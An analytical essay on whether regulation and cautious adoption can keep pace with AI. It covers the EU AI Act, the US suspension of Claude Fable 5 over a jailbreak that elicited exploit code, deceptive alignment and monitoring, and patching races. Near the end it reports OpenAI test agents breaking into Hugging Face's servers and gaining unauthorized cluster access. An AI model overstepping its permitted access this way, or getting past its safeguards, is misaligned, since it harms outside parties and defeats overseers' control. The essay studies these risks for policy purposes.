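The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It could hardly have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by the time the effects were clear, millions of people needed a car to get to work.

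This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and people often confuse it with the pacing problem, which is only that law changes more slowly than technology. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because even a parliament that could pass laws immediately wouldn't know in a technology's first year what will go wrong in its fifth. At the hypothetical hospital group, it would be a pacing problem if a known fault in how the triage assistant ranks chest pain went uncorrected for years because no agency had the power to order a repair. The nurses' slow loss of skill is closer to Collingridge's dilemma, since nobody can measure it until the group already depends on the assistant.

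Two of the sources that expect ordinary regulation to work for AI admit that it might not if AI spreads very fast. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that fast adoption could keep regulators from stepping in "until it is too late". In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that if superintelligence spread at a speed humanity has never seen, we should "not expect typical regulation to be able to do much either". It thought companies would then have to work closely with the executive branch and with safety institutes in several countries. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in light regulation, also wanted minimal new rules for models at about the level of 2025.

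### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI across a whole economy, shows how long such attempts take.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
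| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes an amendment |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act applies, and general enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

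Some useful rules already apply. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, do not apply yet. The Act also classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, which would include a European version of the hospital's assistant.

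The July 2026 amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, its supplier may have until August 2028 to comply, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the delay was meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be put in place first. That is fair, because a supplier can't easily prove its system is accurate enough before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy.

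Firms kept adopting AI while they waited for the standards. About 37% of German firms with at least ten staff used it in 2026. At the recent pace, that share would reach roughly 54% 16 months later. Most of these firms won't be using high-risk systems, but those that are will have had longer to grow dependent on them.

The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the supplier later significantly changes their design. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell as many as they can before the duties begin. Certain systems used by public authorities must still comply, but they have until August 2030, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

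Slow lawmaking did have one advantage, since it let lawmakers add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT took off. The Commission had written its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT appeared and included no such rules. If lawmakers had finished negotiating in the summer of 2022, the Act would have been out of date by the end of the year.

The EU can also legislate quickly when it has to. The amendment entered into force 250 days after it was proposed, six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems.

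### Why the ban on nudification apps was quicker

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to global outrage in 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In March the European Parliament added the ban to the amendment, which was already under discussion. Negotiators agreed on the text in May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

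Lawmakers could act within a year partly because they could attach the ban to an existing bill that had a deadline. A ban is also simpler to write than the high-risk duties, since it needs no technical standard for how well a nudification app should work. The law does have to distinguish these apps from general image generators, which it does by allowing systems with adequate safeguards against making such images. Collingridge's dilemma barely arose, because the harm was clear and few legitimate businesses relied on the banned products.

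The ban took much longer if we count from the first harm instead of the scandal. An app called DeepNude was already making fake nudes of women in 2019.

The ban had also changed little by the end of its first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still online that afternoon. Together the ten had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a law that allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but a site run from outside the EU may ignore a fine. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading, presumably because those companies are easier to reach than the sites.

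### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, switched off after three days

The US government acted much faster in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model without a licence, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

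Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

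Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, companies could hardly release new models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

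The government relied on export controls, which let officials require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without first consulting the public. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

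It is doubtful that the rules covered this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model, and the department had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a similar model, a method called distillation. That would probably not be enough, according to the essay, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct their source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

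According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release.

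Anthropic also tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them reproduced it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

### Whether governments can act this fast again

The models were off less than seven hours after the letter arrived, so a government can act fast. It could do so here because one American company, Anthropic, could cut off access to both models. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's control over access was enough in this case, but the argument does apply to open-weight models. Even if Z.ai had received a similar letter, it could not have recalled the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

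Officials also saved time by skipping steps. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Skipping steps may be acceptable in an emergency, but it makes mistakes more likely. It then took another two and a half weeks to work out what was wrong and what would fix it.

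The suspension also caused fairly little disruption because the models were so new. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers could face interruptions if they had already built Fable 5 into their tools, especially if their software switched to the latest model automatically. But most customers had been using something else the week before, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available.

Suppose the hospital group had been running its triage assistant on Fable 5 for two years and had stopped replacing nurses who left. It sees 1,200 patients a day, so 22,800 people would have come through its emergency departments during a 19-day suspension. The group could switch to an older model, but its reviews take nine months. Unless it had already approved that model, it would have to use it unchecked or run triage without the assistant.

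A simple calculation shows how this would change the government's decision. Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $H$ the harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the disruption. Suspending the model is worthwhile if $pH > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose $H$ is $10 billion. If the disruption from a suspension would cost $50 million in the first week, officials can justify suspending the model when they are just over 0.5% sure of the danger. If the disruption would cost $4 billion two years later, they need to be more than 40% sure. A report that leaves them 10% sure would justify switching the model off in the first week but not two years later.

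The main argument for waiting is that officials would probably know much more about the model after two years. Waiting helps only if their knowledge grows faster than the difficulty of acting on it. When people adopt a model quickly, acting can become harder within months, while evidence of slow harms may still take years to appear.

### Existing law applies from the first day

The best reply to this is that, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, most high-risk sectors already have strict rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. A hospital that harms patients through carelessness is liable for negligence whether the mistake came from a nurse or from software. Medical-device regulators can act against a faulty triage product without waiting for an AI law.

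A regulator with the right powers and data can also be quick. In June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, the US securities regulator approved circuit breakers that paused trading in individual shares. It already supervised the exchanges, which had records of every trade.

Existing law works less well where no regulator is clearly in charge. Companion chatbots like Character.AI's were not medical devices or licensed therapists, so families had to rely on lawsuits. The first lawsuit over a death came 25 months after launch. Sector law can also miss a fault that many organisations share. A court ruling on whether one hospital was careless with one patient doesn't fix the same model in 1,000 other hospitals.

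Clearer rules can speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones in the United States, where registrations rose rapidly after regulators set clear requirements in 2016. Faster adoption under sound rules is mostly good, but a regulator that hopes to gain time by settling who is liable may end up with less time.

### Rules that begin with a capability

Lawmakers could also write rules that take effect when AI becomes able to do something dangerous, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Because they would have decided in advance what should happen, most of the delay in responding would come from testing the model and applying the rule.

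Some laws already come close to this. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. Operations are easier to measure than capabilities, but they are only a rough substitute. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

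Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers based on what AI can do, such as completing weeks-long software projects without human help or automating more than half of AI research. They say governments should reconsider their plans at these points, but don't propose them as legal thresholds. They also think different decisions call for different evidence. New capabilities should prompt safety measures, while help for workers can wait for signs of change in the job market. This advice suits AI that can attack computer systems better than it suits the triage assistant, whose risks depend heavily on how hospitals use it.

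The Fable 5 suspension was in effect an improvised capability trigger. Officials acted on a capability the model had shown, before anyone had reported harm from it, and the two sides then disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. Scores would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A government could build a rule on such a scale, but it would want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

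A capability trigger can also miss the moment when risk increases. In the earlier example, the hospital group stopped checking the rankings from its triage assistant when the assistant's error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. No sensible capability threshold would have separated those two models. A rule could instead take effect once, say, a tenth of hospitals let AI set the queue without review, but official statistics don't yet measure that.

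### When the rules arrive after dependence

If adoption outruns all of these measures, the new rules may describe products that people no longer use. An agency might spend three years writing rules for triage assistants whose rankings a nurse must approve. By then the assistant may be ordering tests and assigning beds, while the nurse presses "approve" without looking. The hospital would obey the rule, but the rule would do little to protect patients.

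Narayanan and Kapoor give a related warning about laws that only distinguish fully automated decisions from all others. Under such a law, a hospital gets no credit for using audits or automatic cut-outs instead of having a nurse approve everything. They also doubt that "high-risk" is a useful label for a whole field such as insurance, where AI might decide a claim or merely read a scanned form. The EU's amendment partly addresses this. AI in regulated products no longer automatically counts as high-risk if it only assists users or improves performance and its failure wouldn't endanger health or safety. That seems sensible, but a tool that only assists when regulators classify it may be making the decisions a year later, even if the software hasn't changed.

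By the time the rules are ready, companies that use AI may also be lobbying against them. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Many of these companies were mainly users of AI. They didn't get everything they asked for, and missing standards were a good reason for delay. But a company that has reorganised its work around AI has much more to lose from a strict rule than one that is still running a trial. For example, a hospital that relies on an AI assistant could truthfully tell a regulator that patients might die if it had to switch the assistant off.

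That would leave the regulator with few good ways to enforce the rules. It could fine the supplier, but the faulty assistant would keep running. If it ordered hospitals to stop using the assistant, some couldn't run their emergency departments. It would probably give hospitals a long time to switch instead, and patients would still be exposed to the fault during that time.

Regulators could avoid some of this by setting conditions before hospitals connect the assistant. They could require each hospital to keep enough trained nurses to run triage by hand, or to have a second system tested and ready to take over. A hospital that still has all its nurses could meet the first condition fairly cheaply, but one that has let them go would have to start recruiting.

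## Relying on cautious users and a resilient society

A careful hospital might keep enough trained nurses to do triage without AI even if no regulator required it. Some people hope that most organisations will be this careful with AI, and that society can cope when a few aren't.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use this idea to answer the well-known worry that an AI told to make paperclips might take the order literally and seize the world's resources to make more. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. Before anyone let it make important decisions, it would have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it long before they let it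 run a factory.

Caution would filter out badly behaved systems only if organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. The system's faults also have to show up in the minor tasks, and good behaviour there has to predict good behaviour later. Finally, competition must not push organisations into cutting the testing short.

### Who does the testing

Hospitals usually test a triage system before using it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast AI progress, grants that even the most aggressive hospital is probably careful. But it argues that people now often adopt AI without going through the hospital, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor who asks ChatGPT what is wrong with a treatment plan bypasses the hospital's committee, contract and trial.

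The same critique argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. In July 2025, an untested update to Grok led the chatbot to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. xAI briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the figures about doctors. Most tasks are mundane even in high-risk jobs, they wrote, and surveys of doctors who use AI count tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In one such survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible because even an unreliable AI can help catch mistakes, and because malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from letting the AI make the decision.

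The surveys behind the 76% and the 12% presumably asked different questions, and both are now old. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. But patients then rely on that doctor's judgement instead of the hospital's testing, which was supposed to be the filter. Without a trial, the hospital won't know how often the chatbot misses something.

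Institutions sometimes skip the testing too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a New York City chatbot, evidently poorly tested, that told businesses to break the law.

### Faults that minor tasks don't reveal

Anyone can see that a robot has failed if it steals paperclips. It is much harder to rule out a rare fault by giving a system small jobs. If a system fails at a constant rate $p$, the chance that it completes $n$ tasks without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

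$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The hypothetical hospital group, with 1,200 patients a day, could collect 3,000 clean rankings in two and a half days. That would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need 3 million clean rankings, which would take nearly seven years. A thousand groups of the same size could collect that many in two and a half days by pooling their results, so wide adoption can speed up the testing. But every group would have to check every ranking, and the supplier would have to leave the model unchanged.

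The minor tasks also have to resemble the major ones. If an assistant has written discharge letters for a year without a complaint, the hospital still has little evidence of how the assistant would triage a patient with chest pain.

### A system that behaves well only while the stakes are low

AI researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to follow its developer's intentions during testing and early use, then behaves harmfully once it has enough power. Testing such a system on minor tasks would only make people more willing to trust it with major ones. Similarly, an embezzler may handle the petty cash honestly for ten years, get access to the main account because of that record, and only then steal.

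Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already look for deception in safety evaluations. They can also examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch it. A deceptive system that got past all this would still face the ordinary safeguards on important decisions, such as financial controls and safety rules.

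This answer is reasonable, but it replaces the filter with two other protections: the developer's ability to detect deception, which a cautious hospital can't supply, and controls that apply however good the system's record is. Banks guard against embezzlement in a similar way, requiring audits and second signatures even from trusted staff. For such controls to work with AI, organisations would have to keep them after coming to trust the system, when the temptation to save money by dropping them would be strongest.

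The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better. It doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. Good email filters will stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry that its own staff may be secretly working for a rival.

Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They concede in a footnote to AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.

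### When competitors are in a hurry

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be careful mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Driverless cars are their best example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Cruise expanded aggressively and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence.

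The Cruise case also shows how much this depends on regulators, since Cruise could lose its licence only because it was required to have one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to cut corners on safety have been extremely common, including in the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries. Companies cut corners when other people bore the cost, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Harm from social media is hard to trace to a product, and neither the market nor regulators acted in time. Cautious adoption therefore can't make up for late regulation, because in many industries it needs that regulation to work.

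*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the companies building AI are also racing each other. Even a company that cares about safety may tolerate errors if it thinks winning will make the world safer. It also points out that the American military already uses AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is classified. That is a fair limit for one essay, but it excludes some of the decisions where a badly behaved system could do the most harm.

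### Avoid, defend, remedy

If some unsafe systems get through, society can still try to limit the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. The paper compares it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

Some researchers think restrictions on models will become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. A government that wanted to control every model above a given level of capability would have to police more and more developers, perhaps eventually including individuals.

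In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are scam messages tailored to particular people. The criminal wants to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign government. Someone could intervene at three points after the AI becomes available.

| What happens | Type of response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal writes and sends the emails | Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
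| An employee is fooled and the criminal gets in | Defend | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let very few people open sensitive files |
| The foreign government uses the secrets | Remedy | Keep some false documents among the real ones, discourage staff with relevant know-how from working for that government |

None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used, so they would also work against an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

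Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. This can be very slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent. They therefore recommend, among other measures, that companies release advanced systems in stages to give everyone else more time, which means adaptation still depends partly on developers holding models back.

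### Attackers don't have to reorganise

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI. He agreed that the economy so far looked normal. American unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he was much more worried about AI's dangers, and thought they might justify extraordinary rules that keep some products off the market.

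Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their argument about slow adoption was about jobs and the economy. They said the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

Defenders usually take longer than attackers to start using AI. Before a hospital group can use it to look for holes in its own systems, it has to find the money, negotiate a contract and get permission to scan machines that patients depend on, while a criminal can start the same afternoon. Slow adoption protects the hospital's patients from a faulty triage assistant, but it also leaves the hospital more exposed to attack.

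Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer stronger defences to restrictions on models. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. (The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June arguably did all three.) Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, but they were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

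Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet as a precedent. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, testing their code automatically and paying people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was painful, and they don't expect the change to AI to be smooth by default. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and will be at real risk. They consider Project Glasswing important but not enough for these organisations, which need help to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

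They also acknowledge why governments have neglected this work. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government handles badly, whereas the president can restrict a company with a single order. This is a serious problem for their plan, because if open models catch up in about five months, a school district that sets its budget once a year may not have approved the money by then. Their best reply is that restrictions would only work for those same few months, and that society would be worse off if it had not used the time to improve its defences.

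### The outages of November 2026

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October 2026 after two critical flaws were discovered in PHP. About 70% of websites rely on this programming language. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) credits an OpenAI model with a key role in finding the problem. According to *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026), details leaked while researchers were still rushing to patch it, and attempted attacks surged.

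Three weeks later, several large organisations had outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones.

| Date | Organisation | What stopped working | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer |
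| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All departures in the US, for over four hours | Network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments, which were delayed | Software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights, which were delayed | System outage |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and Apple Music | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | Technical issue |
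| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

No evidence links these outages to one another or to a cyberattack. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

Only the NSA's outage is known to be connected to the rush to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected when technicians patched them after the PHP alert. The disruption lasted three days, though intelligence work continued (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). It was not clear at the time whether AI or people had found the PHP flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

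The outages are weak evidence that AI is causing a wave of bad patches. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and waiting a few weeks to install the fix would not have revealed a defect that stayed hidden for months. But the NSA's case shows that adapting quickly can do damage even without an attacker.

Organisations used to protect themselves from bad patches by waiting for others to discover whether they broke anything. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that his staff let patches "bake in" this way when he ran Chicago's computer systems. He thinks organisations can no longer safely wait, since attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days.

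A simple model shows why hurrying can be the right decision and still be costly. Let $w$ be the number of days that the hospital group waits before installing a patch. The expected cost is

$$C(w) = Bb\,e^{-w/\tau} + Aaw.$$

Here $B$ is the cost of an outage and $b$ is the chance that the patch causes one if the group installs it at once. That chance falls as other users find the faults, at a speed set by $\tau$. $A$ is the cost of a break-in and $a$ is the chance of one on each day without the patch.

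Suppose a patch installed immediately has a 5% chance of causing an outage that would cost $1 million, and $\tau$ is ten days. Each day the group waits, it has a one in 10,000 chance of a break-in that would cost $10 million. The group should wait 16 days, for an expected cost of about $26,000. Now suppose AI makes attackers five times as likely to get in. The group should then install the patch at once, for an expected cost of $50,000, because waiting 16 days would cost about $90,000. Although this is the best choice, it raises the chance that each patch causes an outage from 1% to 5%.

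### When everyone has to move quickly

Fast adoption makes organisations more likely to skip the testing that was supposed to filter out unsafe systems. According to Goldstein, the only question many technology teams heard from their bosses over the past 18 months was how much AI they were using. He cites a KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. Careful adoption and fast patching also need the same people. If the hospital group's few technicians spend November installing urgent fixes, they can't spend it testing the triage assistant.

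Organisations may also stop making separate judgements. When the first ten hospitals report good results with an assistant, the next hundred may reasonably decide not to test it themselves. If they all use the same supplier's model, they will share any fault that the first ten missed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of this risk when many products rely on one model, and compare it to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

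The slowest defenders would probably fall further behind. A bank with its own security staff can use AI to find and fix its weaknesses within days, while a school with one part-time technician may take months. As banks become harder to break into, criminals have more reason to attack schools, and cheap AI agents let them attack many at once. Average security could improve even as schools became less safe.

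Those organisations may do better with measures that don't require them to keep up with attackers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid.

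## AI companies' own use of models before release

Developers use safety checks before public release to try to keep a faulty AI system from reaching a hospital, whereas backup power helps the hospital after the system has caused trouble. Checking at release makes sense if a model can do little harm before it has customers. That was roughly true when unreleased models only answered test questions, but it is much less true when the company's engineers have already used the model in their work for months.

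### Almost no adoption lag

The hypothetical hospital group let the triage model move patients up the waiting list ten months after the model first did well on old records. During that time, the group had to hear about the model, negotiate a contract, run a trial and connect the model to its software. The company that built the model can skip most of these steps when it uses the model itself. Its staff see the test results first, it controls the servers, and it has nobody to negotiate with. If coding agents already work in its systems, the company can switch them all to a new model at once, as with the overnight update that reached 1,000 hospitals.

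The other usual obstacles to adoption are weaker too. Many of the staff are programmers, who have adopted AI quickly elsewhere, and they already have much of the unwritten knowledge an agent would need. The companies also have a strong motive, since a model that speeds up research could help them finish their next model before a rival does.

### How much of the work AI does

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies. In June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to an Anthropic securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

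Those figures measure who wrote the code but don't cover who decided what to write. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Google DeepMind's figures seem more modest. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

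| Company | Finding | How the company measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% of code in September | Share of code contributions |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development in August | Ratings by Anthropic's own models, counting work that people supervised |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% of code changes needed a person | Share of changes that a person steered or contributed to |
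| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up by October | Trend in an internal index of model capability |

The two companies may be closer than these numbers suggest. If Claude leads a project under a researcher's supervision, Anthropic counts it towards its 26%, but Google might count the same project among the 88% that needed a person.

Google's statements are harder to reconcile. In an October report, it attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without that help. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing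 newer work, or speaking less precisely than the October report.

More code doesn't mean equally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A simple illustration shows how much smaller the gain in research could be. Let $C$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human effort on everything else, and suppose code accounts for a third of what makes research productive:

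$$Y=C^{1/3}H^{2/3}.$$

If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output, since $8^{1/3}=2$. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and researchers' output had more than doubled in all of them. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic wrote in August that its research was significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This may be because researchers get more done but then wait for computers to run their experiments.

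Outsiders can't easily check such claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey cited in it was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of the research itself.

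### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check at public release would never have happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the dates.

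| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents with internet access they shouldn't have |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

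The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices (METR, 2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two.

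OpenAI took eight days to detect what its own agents were doing, by which time the victim had been public about it for three days. OpenAI already monitored most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make this kind of behaviour over 100 times less likely. OpenAI had left such protections off to see what the models could do.

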